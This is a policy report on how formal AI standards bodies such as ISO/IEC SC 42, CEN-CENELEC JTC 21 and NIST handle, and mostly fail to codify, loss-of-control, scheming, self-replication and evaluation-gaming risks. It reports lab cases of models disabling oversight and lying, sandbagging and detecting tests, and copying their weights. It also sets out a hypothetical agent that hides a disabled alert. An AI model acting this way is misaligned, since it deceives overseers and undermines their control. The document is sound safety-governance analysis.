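# Why consensus standards processes rarely codify loss-of-control and deception risks

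## How formal AI standards are made, and what loss of control and deception mean

Technical standards are agreed documents on how to make, test, describe or manage something. They fix the size of shipping containers and bank cards, and set out quality management routines for many factories and hospitals. Since 2018 an international committee has also been writing standards for artificial intelligence. National delegations draft these standards and approve them by ballot, and companies, auditors and regulators then use them. Over the same period, AI laboratories and governments have come to worry that AI systems could slip out of human control, deceive the people who oversee them, or behave well only during tests. The committee's standards rarely cover these risks.

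### What a standard is and who writes it

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2 (ISO/IEC, 2004), a general vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO and IEC confirmed the guide as current in February 2026. As Croatia's national body, HZN, gives the definition, a standard is a document that its makers have agreed by consensus and a recognised body has approved. It sets out "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" that many people can use again and again, and its purpose is to achieve "the optimum degree of order" for the situation. A note adds that standards "should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience".

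Consensus in this definition means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues, so a text can have consensus while some members still dislike it. In their current rules of procedure, ISO/IEC (2026) treat resolving substantial objections as necessary for an international standard and ask committees to leave enough time before the approval stage to negotiate significant technical disagreements.

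A formal standard must be agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, which excludes some influential documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and companies in many countries use it. NIST consulted widely, but its own staff settled the text and no national delegations voted on it. The framework is therefore government guidance, which NIST can revise on its own authority, rather than a consensus standard.

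International AI standards come from SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. JTC 1 involves 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025*, 2026). SC 42 first met in April 2018. It covers foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases, governance, computational approaches, testing, and ethical and societal concerns (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

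In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, two of the standards organisations that EU law recognises, set up a committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to write AI standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

Both committees draw on the work of national committees. ANSI is the US member of ISO, and a committee of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) prepares the US position on SC 42's drafts. Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI run similar committees. An engineer or researcher who wants to work on an AI standard applies to their national body, which sends experts to the international or European working groups. In ISO and IEC working groups, these experts give their own views, but the national body casts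 the vote.

### How one document became a standard

EN 18286 is the first standard CEN and CENELEC have published in support of the AI Act. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records a provider of AI systems uses to keep its products in line with the law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the Act, and Article 17, on quality management, needed one. SC 42 published its own management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. European standards may adopt international ones in full, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. A proposal for a new work item was approved in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

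A working group then wrote the text. DIN (2026) lists the group as working group 2 of JTC 21, "Operational aspects", and names a German committee on foundational standards and conformity as its national counterpart. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and counsellors, from the plenary down to the task groups. They look for quality problems in the drafts and check that they fit the Act, but do not write them.

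An SC 42 text then becomes a committee draft, which circulates among the committee's members for study. Once they reach consensus, it becomes a draft international standard and goes to a ballot of all member bodies, followed later by a confirming vote on the final draft. Both votes require approval from three quarters of those voting (ISO, 2026). The early work can be slow. For ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42 set up an advisory group in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. The standard was published a little over four years after the advisory group began.

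EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members, the national bodies of 34 countries, which had twelve weeks to vote and comment. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies, could comment but not vote.

In those weeks, a national body follows a pattern that ISO/IEC set out for their own committees. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, and where a country has separate ISO and IEC members, they must form a single delegation. The national body must settle its technical position at home, taking account of all the interests concerned, and state it early. The rules discourage delegates from raising substantial new points at a meeting, because other delegations would have no chance to consult their own countries. If a national body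 lacks a national consensus or expert input on a ballot, the rules encourage it to abstain. A single researcher who brings a concern to a national committee therefore has to persuade that committee before the concern can influence the country's vote.

JTC 21 revised the draft after the enquiry. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July, and BSI, the British national body, announced publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Adoption came more than three years after the Commission's request and 21 months after the approval of the work item.

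### Why a voluntary document carries weight

EN 18286 is voluntary, and its force comes from the legal presumption of conformity. After a standard that the Commission requested is published, the Commission reviews it and, if the text reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Publication alone does not have this effect, and CEN's catalogue still listed EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized" when the formal vote closed.

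A provider may ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but it must then work out what Article 17 demands. Most firms will probably prefer the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity. In practice, the experts who write a harmonised standard settle much of what the law will require of a company from day to day. A company that has followed the standard has little legal reason to look for hazards it leaves out.

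The standards now being prepared cover high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. For general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, the Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity.

Trade law also puts pressure on governments to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A country that wants an AI rule stricter than an ISO standard on the same point may have to defend the difference.

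Certification and purchasing work through the market. An auditor can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate, which the company shows to customers and insurers. In 2022, SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on requirements for the auditors. When a ministry or a bank writes a standard into a tender, the winning supplier must follow it even if the law doesn't require it.

### Loss of control

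*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the fullest intergovernmental account of loss-of-control and deception risks. More than 100 experts worked on it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes an AI system that merely gives a wrong or unwanted answer. It also excludes a society gradually handing its decisions over to AI, which the report calls passive loss of control and treats separately.

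In their analysis, an AI system would need both the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to execute code and move money. Experts disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

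Other definitions are broader. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception and self-replication among the possible sources. It does not require the loss to be hard to reverse. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found that uses of the term range from permanent loss of oversight to temporary deviations from intended behaviour. They concluded that neither the EU code nor California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight.

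### Scheming, replication and gaming in the laboratory

An AI system is **scheming** when it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* does not include the word, but Bengio and colleagues describe tests for the same behaviour, in which developers check whether a model pursues goals that conflict with their intentions and conceals this from oversight.

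An AI system can learn an aim that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that fitted the training data but was wrong. Such an error becomes scheming when the system also conceals its aim. In experiments from 2024, for example, a model that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

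In 2025, Schoen and colleagues tested for a quieter form of deception called sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. They gave OpenAI's o3 model questions from an evaluation of dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might have consequences, such as a procedure to make it "unlearn" the capability. In a sample of o3's reasoning before it answered, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, the model raised the option of deliberately doing badly in order to be deployed. This is direct evidence that the strategy can appear in a model's reasoning, but a single sample does not establish how often it appears or whether o3 went on to lower its score. In the same passage, o3 also conjectured that the question was a test of alignment, which makes it harder to infer what the model would do in ordinary use.

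**Autonomous replication** means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. Shutting down one copy would then no longer shut down the system. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested parts of this process separately by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o a range of tasks that a self-copying system would have to complete. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, and their results on the other tasks varied more. Models of that period could not reliably complete some key steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks.

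Success on separate tasks is weaker evidence than a complete escape would be, because a real system would need to perform the steps in sequence while people tried to stop it. The result also covers only two models, from 2024 and early 2025, and sets no upper limit on what later models can do. An earlier laboratory study had gone further on one step. When it had the opportunity, a model copied to new servers what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

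**Evaluation gaming** covers two ways a test result can mislead. An AI system may behave differently in a test than in use, which requires it to detect signs that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability situational awareness. Or the system may exploit a flaw in the test to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Sandbagging also counts as evaluation gaming when it hides an ability from evaluators.

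"Lazy Checklist", another test by Schoen and colleagues, illustrates the first kind. The researchers gave o3 unrealistic tasks and checked whether it would falsely mark them as complete. In the published sample, the model's reasoning text stated that the tasks made no sense and raised the possibility that they were "a clue for a policy test". Once a model has identified a test in this way, an honest answer is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

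By February 2026, the evidence for this behaviour was no longer limited to single experiments. Bengio and colleagues reported that models regularly identified evaluation prompts as tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. Countermeasures had reduced such behaviour without eliminating it, and penalising it sometimes taught models to produce outputs that evade monitoring. These findings make it harder to rely on testing to certify a model.

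Laboratories and governments discuss these risks openly. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk. Yet formal standards seldom cover these risks. When Carlucci and colleagues wanted to compare their methods with an established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, there was none to use.

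## What current AI standards say about these risks

Even without a risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, standards that cover all AI systems could address scheming, autonomous replication or evaluation gaming. Three questions help establish whether they do: does the standard name the risk, does it require an action specific to that risk beyond a general duty to manage risks, and does it set a criterion that a developer could fail? The criterion matters most in practice, because without one an auditor can only check that the developer followed a procedure.

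Eight documents are the most likely to address these risks. ISO sells most of its texts, so the public evidence about them varies. The full text of ISO/IEC 42001 is available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which adopts it unchanged as a national standard. A free preview of ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains the definitions, the opening of the main text and a list of the remaining clauses. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes much of ISO/IEC 23894 while comparing it with company policies. Summaries of ISO/IEC 42005 appear in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) and in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency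 for telecommunications.

BSI publishes the scope of the TS 22440 series, which is still in preparation. The AI Act sets out what the draft European standard on risk management must cover. NIST's documents are free. A guide for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the main provisions of NIST's framework.

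| Document | Basis | Scheming | Autonomous replication | Evaluation gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Full text | Not named; general duties only; no criterion | Not named; theft of models by outsiders is the nearest threat; no criterion | Not named; advice to make tests resemble real use; no criterion |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Summary by Ziosi and colleagues | Not named; general risk process; no criterion | Not named; general risk process; no criterion | Not named; advice to combine several methods of analysis; no criterion |
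| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Summaries by ISO/IEC JTC 1 and ITU | Not named; general assessment method; no criterion | Not named; general assessment method; no criterion | Not named; general assessment method; no criterion |
| TS 8200, controllability | Preview | "System defection" named as a cause of an out-of-control state; controllability requirements; no criterion for deception | Not named; controllability requirements; no criterion for copying | Not named; tests of controllability; no criterion for gaming |
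| TS 22440 series, functional safety (draft) | Summary of scope by BSI | Not named; non-AI safeguards could limit the damage; no criterion | Not named; no specific action or criterion | Not named; no specific action or criterion |
| European risk management standard (draft) | Summary of its legal brief | Not named; general duty to manage risks; provider's own metrics | Not named; general duty to manage risks; provider's own metrics | Not named; duty to test; provider's own metrics |
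| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Excerpts in Barrett and colleagues | Not named; means to deactivate a system; no criterion | Not named; means to deactivate a system; no criterion | Not named; duty to record what nobody can measure; no criterion |
| NIST generative AI profile | Summary of its risk categories | Not a category | Not a category | Not a category |

None of this material mentions autonomous replication or evaluation gaming. Only TS 8200 comes close to mentioning scheming, with two words in a note. A developer could meet every criterion in this material with a model that deceived its overseers, copied itself or behaved differently during testing.

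### General duties and the hazards they list

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, keep records, audit themselves and improve. An annex lists 38 "controls". In this standard, a control is any measure that changes a risk, such as a policy or a review, and need not affect whether people can direct or stop an AI system.

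Hazards appear mainly as examples. An annex lists seven sources of risk: complex environments, lack of transparency, level of automation, machine-learning data, hardware, the system's life cycle and technology readiness. None of the seven concerns a system with aims of its own. Level of automation is the closest to loss of control, but its entry is a single sentence about possible effects on areas such as safety, fairness and security.

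Guidance elsewhere in the standard is more specific. It mentions deepfakes that influence elections, bias in criminal justice, malfunctions in self-driving cars and the emissions from computing. On security, it names data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model stealing and model inversion (recovering training data from a model), all of which are attacks by a person on the model. Protection against theft could also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights to another server, but a company would have to make that connection itself.

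*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 follows the first definition but lets a company adopt the second. Under the standard, a company identifies risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, then assesses the consequences of each for itself, individuals and societies.

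That first step could miss a danger to society that does not threaten the company's objectives. As a safeguard, the standard requires a separate assessment of how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. The wording is broad enough to cover a system that acts against its operators, but the assessment will include that risk only if someone at the company thinks of it.

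ISO/IEC 23894 offers guidance on managing AI risks and, according to a note in ISO/IEC 42001, covers the same objectives and risk sources as that standard in more detail. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk-management standards of this kind as setting out procedures for finding risks rather than a list of risks to look for. ISO/IEC 23894 also recommends using several complementary techniques to analyse highly uncertain events. This advice is useful for evaluation gaming because a model that can fool one test may have more trouble with several different kinds of evidence.

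ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is also guidance. ITU describes it as an eight-step method for assessing an individual system. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's summary, the method helps organisations identify, evaluate and document effects on individuals, groups and society, and align their systems with values such as fairness, safety and human-centred design. An assessor could count loss of control as an effect on society, but the summary does not mention it.

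These documents share a design that lets a hospital, a bank and an AI laboratory all use the same management standard, and a laboratory that already worries about scheming can address it through its risk process. As a result, the text has spread widely. Besides the Indian adoption, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), from Slovenia's standards institute, is a European edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The drawback is that a company that has never considered scheming can follow every clause and still not consider it.

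### Controllability and safety functions

TS 8200, prepared by SC 42, is the main exception. It deals directly with whether someone outside an AI system can intervene in what the system does. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still under development or lack enough agreement for a full international standard.

The document defines a controller as a human or another external agent that controls the system through control points, which are parts of the system's interface such as a switch or a software function. A system is controllable if it can show its state to the controller and if it accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. The document also covers handing control from one party to another, including the resources this takes and what can go wrong during the handover.

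Its definitions come close to addressing loss of control. A "safe state" is one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, although ISO/IEC do not define "loss of control". In an "out of control state", the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". A note lists communication interruption, system defection, resource limitation and security as possible reasons.

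"System defection" could describe an AI system that turns against its operators. But the term is not among the document's 31 definitions, and it appears in a list with lost connections and scarce resources, so it may only mean that the system has a defect. The out-of-control state is also much milder than loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since it would include a drone that loses its radio link for a minute.

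Scheming doesn't fit the two conditions well. The definition of the out-of-control state covers a system that *cannot* follow instructions, but a scheming system may be able to follow them and only appear to. The controller also depends on what the system reveals about its state. The document recommends that qualified people be able to observe each state through logs and debugging tools, which would help if those records did not depend on what the system reports about itself. Replication is a different problem, because a controller who holds every control point of one system may have none for a copy on someone else's server.

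According to its table of contents, TS 8200 sets requirements for controllability, with separate ones for systems that keep learning, and grades systems by level. It also has clauses on functional testing and on validating a system after the fact. A developer could probably fail some of these requirements, which makes the document stronger than the general standards. Its headings don't include deception, copying or behaviour under test.

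The TS 22440 series approaches the problem from functional safety, the part of engineering concerned with protective systems that must work correctly, such as a machine's emergency stop. BSI says the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional technology that keeps a system using AI safe, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The second is the relevant one here because a mechanical or simple electronic limit on what an AI system can do will work even if the system misreports its intentions. Such limits suit a robot arm better than a language model with internet access, where the harmful act may be an ordinary-looking message or command.

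The series is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked applications, closed on 11 April 2026. SC 42 plans joint ballots with the IEC committee on functional safety and with JTC 21, so the text may eventually matter in Europe too.

### The European draft and NIST's framework

JTC 21's risk management standard will support Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. This improves on ISO/IEC 42001 because a provider could fail such a test. But Article 9 does not name scheming, replication or gaming, and a provider would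 have to consider them only as possible causes of harm from a high-risk system.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is only guidance, but it takes the firmest position of these documents. It says that organisations should safely stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks well enough. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent provision. The framework also advises organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose behaviour departs from their intended use, and to assign responsibility for using them. This would normally cover a model that hides its actions from its operators.

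Other provisions soften the effect. The organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so it largely decides when a risk is unacceptable. For risks it cannot or will not measure, it need only document them properly and consider how to track them. This is an honest way to handle risks such as evaluation gaming, for which reliable measurements may not exist, but it does not set a test that an organisation could fail.

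NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 do not match closely on shutting systems down. NIST published a table that pairs each outcome in its framework with clauses in the final draft of the ISO standard. For the safe decommissioning of AI systems, the table cites the guidance on operation and monitoring. In the published standard, that guidance covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support, but not how to retire a system.

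NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It covers twelve risks, including false but confident output, data privacy, information security and easier access to knowledge about chemical or biological weapons. Scheming, autonomous replication and evaluation gaming are not among the twelve.

Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, later filled part of this gap with a guide that follows the structure of NIST's framework and draws on its generative AI profile. The January 2025 update expanded the guide's treatment of deception, situational awareness and sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities. The guide also lists "loss of understanding and control of an AI system" among the factors that could lead to catastrophic harm. These risks therefore fit within NIST's structure, and a small group of researchers could add them without waiting for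 national bodies to vote.

### What company frameworks have that the standards lack

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. They went stage by stage, from allocating responsibility to treating risks, and found that the frameworks contain much of what the standards lack, and vice versa.

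The standards have a more complete method than the company frameworks. They define risk and require organisations to justify the criteria by which they judge it. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management ultimately responsible for risks and distinguish it from the bodies that oversee risk management. An organisation must also provide enough people and money for the work, which most of the company frameworks leave vague or omit. Guide 51 adds that risk should be evaluated both before and after safeguards are in place, and it ranks safe design first among safeguards, followed by protective devices and then information for users.

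The company frameworks rarely explain why a threshold is set where it is. Most define their thresholds by describing a catastrophic scenario or a dangerous capability, whereas other high-risk industries often use numbers. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The frameworks also seldom show how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm, so it is hard to know whether two companies' thresholds, or even two thresholds at one company, represent the same level of risk.

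The frameworks do have specific content. They begin with a list of severe risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They tie capability thresholds to decisions, and Meta's options include stopping development. Some companies run a light test, then a deeper one if the first shows warning signs, a sequence that Guide 51 does not mention. Several involve outside experts or testers. Safeguards such as staged release and misuse filters are rare in AI risk standards, and none of the three standards compared explicitly covers reporting serious incidents.

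Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the rigour of one side with the concreteness of the other. They studied only published documents from five companies, which they chose because their frameworks were among the oldest and most established. They acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

A document combining the standards and the company frameworks would be better than either on most points, but it would still handle evaluation gaming poorly. The company frameworks rely mainly on model evaluations, and the standards' more careful method for turning results into risk estimates would not help if the model had distorted the results. Following the recommendation to use methods beyond evaluations would reduce this dependence. The memo does not discuss models that recognise a test and change their behaviour.

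### What SC 42 plans to write

SC 42's September 2025 business plan covers the preceding year. By then the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 active projects, 17 of them new. None of the eight documents it published that year is about scheming, replication or gaming. They cover two aspects of data quality, the treatment of bias, explainability, environmental sustainability, beneficial AI, impact assessment, and requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems.

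The plan does not give all 61 titles, but it does name about sixteen new areas of work. Many are technical or sectoral, such as data profiles, healthcare terminology and AI in financial services. None has one of the three risks in its name. On a generous reading, five could touch on them:

- reporting of AI incidents, if the categories include concealed or unauthorised actions
- risks in generative AI
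- resilience assessment
- human-machine teaming, where it concerns oversight
- a series of standards on testing AI systems

Including the TS 22440 series, six strands of work might eventually address part of the problem. Whether they do depends on what the drafts contain. The work on incident reporting, for instance, could help spot early cases of scheming, or it could cover only biased decisions and data leaks.

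The committee's subgroups also outlined the work they expect to do within a year, within three years and after five. The data group listed data management for AI agents as a task for the coming year, and the use cases group planned to identify projects on agents within three years. The computational approaches group listed a "potential AGI related topic" under "5 years+". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

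ISO/IEC JTC 1 records the entry without a title, scope or further description, and it may have nothing to do with control. Its place in the plan is still informative. The group that made it otherwise works on topics such as training efficiency and lightweight models. SC 42's trustworthiness group, which would suit the subject better, does not appear among the printed examples. Five years from the plan's date is September 2030, and a standard would normally take several years more.

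### A certified company whose model hid an action

Suppose a software company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and runs an AI agent that maintains its customers' databases. An engineer compares the server records with the agent's report and finds that the agent switched off an alert and did not report it. The text of the standard, as adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, shows what happens next.

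The company first has to decide whether this is a nonconformity, which the standard defines as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A requirement can be an explicit rule or an expectation implied by custom and common practice. If the specification obliged the agent to report every change, the omission is a nonconformity. If it did not, the engineer can argue that operators naturally expect truthful reports, and a manager can reply that the agent met its specification. The standard has no provision on deception to settle this disagreement.

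A company that accepts that it has a nonconformity must correct the problem and deal with the consequences. It must also review the causes, look for similar cases that exist or could occur, and consider how to prevent a repeat. It must then take any action needed, check whether the action worked, and keep records throughout. An engineer whose managers would rather forget the episode can point to these duties. The company may also have adopted the standard's control on raising concerns, whose guidance includes confidential channels and protection from reprisals.

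The standard does not specify the correction, so the company might retrain the agent, reduce its permissions, replace it or add a sentence to its instructions. Corrective action must be "appropriate to the effects", and the effects may have been trivial if nothing went wrong while the alert was off. A small fix could then satisfy the clause, even though the concealment might be a sign of a more serious problem with the agent.

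Much the same applies to the risk assessment, which the company must repeat at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. The company decides whether this discovery is significant. It then compares the risk with criteria it wrote itself, and the managers it has designated approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. A cautious company could adopt the criterion that no concealed action is acceptable, and this rule would have force because internal audits must check the company against its own requirements. Another company could set a far looser criterion and conform equally well.

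Logging probably made the discovery possible. One of the 38 controls requires event logs, at least while the system is in use, and the guidance recommends using them to detect operation outside the intended conditions. Companies need not adopt every control, but they must justify leaving one out. The guidance does not advise keeping logs where the AI system cannot alter them, but a general clause requires companies to protect their records against loss of integrity, and a careful auditor might apply it to this case.

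The guidance gives human oversight more attention than deception. It suggests human reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions, training for the people who oversee it, and instructions for users on how and when to override it. It also suggests a plan for failures, which can include returning to an earlier version or turning features off. These measures would help the company contain the agent once someone noticed the problem. They do less to reveal an action that the agent left out of its report, because reviewers who check only the outputs would see nothing unusual.

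The company would presumably test the agent before restoring its permissions. The guidance recommends test conditions that match real operation as closely as possible, which also makes it harder for a model to tell a test from ordinary work. The company chooses the pass mark and does not have to consider whether the agent behaved well because it recognised the test.

The company may also have to tell its customers. One control calls for a plan for communicating incidents to users, and the guidance advises the company to find out what contracts and laws require. The standard itself creates no duty to inform a regulator, other developers or the public. If the underlying model came from a supplier, the guidance advises the company to require corrective action from that supplier, which could at least alert the people who trained the model to the problem.

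At the next certification audit, the company can show its record of the nonconformity, the revised risk assessment and the managers' approval. If those are in order, nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 prevents the company from keeping the agent in service, even if nobody knows why the agent hid its actions.

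## The view that committee membership decides the content

One explanation for these gaps is that a standard reflects the interests and knowledge of the people who wrote it. It often combines the claim that large companies dominate the committees and soften anything that would cost them money with the claim that the people who study loss of control do not take part. Both could be true, but each would affect the text of a standard differently.

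Companies pay to meet every requirement, whatever its subject. If corporate dominance is the cause, the whole standard should therefore be weakly worded, with recommendations instead of requirements, procedures instead of results, and pass marks that companies set for themselves. It could still list many risks, because naming a risk adds little expense. If missing expertise is the cause, the standard should leave out hazards that nobody on the committee knew well, but it could be strict about the ones that members did know.

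ISO/IEC 42001 partly fits each prediction. A company sets its own criteria even for hazards the standard mentions, such as bias in criminal justice. Corporate dominance could explain this, but so could the need to suit every kind of organisation. Dominance explains the omission of scheming less well. SC 42 has published documents on bias, even though bias can bring companies expense and lawsuits. Companies that accepted those documents had no obvious commercial reason to resist a sentence about models that deceive their operators.

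### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. Its report, *Bias baked in* (2025), lists 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

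The researchers also included people whom others described as members in LinkedIn posts, and found a few more through conference biographies. They could not confirm every membership. They saw no reason to expect bias in who publicizes their membership, but this seems optimistic because a consultant has more to gain from doing so than a civil servant does.

The size of the committee is also unclear. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, while ITU says over 300. *European standardization in flux*, a June 2026 article by Hennessy and Mügge that draws on documents and ten off-the-record interviews, gives a figure of more than 1,000. These totals probably count different kinds of participant. Depending on which one is right, the sample covers between about 14% and 70% of the committee.

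A survey from inside JTC 21 suggests that industry does not hold a majority on the committee. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on a closed platform.

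The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Much depends on how consultants are classified, since they do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, 62% of that sample would count as non-corporate.

The evidence from national committees, which settle each country's position, is firmer because some national bodies publish their membership. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, a Euronews article on the group's findings, that the corporate share was 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 British members. These are only three of the 34 countries whose bodies vote on European standards, though France and the UK are among the more influential.

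Membership lists also don't show how few people do the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of AI standards and at most five write them. Large companies can afford to employ people for this work. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, but can still affect a meeting by choosing what to emphasize and when to ask questions.

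SC 42 had 51 participating national members and 26 observers in November 2025, according to Hennessy and Mügge. No recent public count shows who employs its experts. When Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. People active in both committees described SC 42 as much more corporate than JTC 21.

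### Whether companies soften the text

A majority of seats does not prove that companies weakened anything, and the evidence that they did comes mostly from interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory spoke to more than ten people active in European AI standards. One recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same argument, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had seen an expert in one delegation defend a comment by a company colleague in another delegation.

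The best-documented dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who worked in both committees, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the text in SC 42 was also the editor for this item in JTC 21. Other experts objected that the standard deals with organisations while the Act deals with products, and that its definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

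The companies did not get their way, because the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. Corporate dominance therefore explains the international text better than the European one. The same expert said that industry lobbying often kept ISO and IEC documents to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with SC 42's standards, which contain few firm criteria.

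Critics of the companies also have less access to the international committees. In Europe, designated organisations representing workers, consumers, small firms and the environment may join a technical committee by right. They must apply to join international committees, and Hennessy and Mügge note that some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from three of these four groups.

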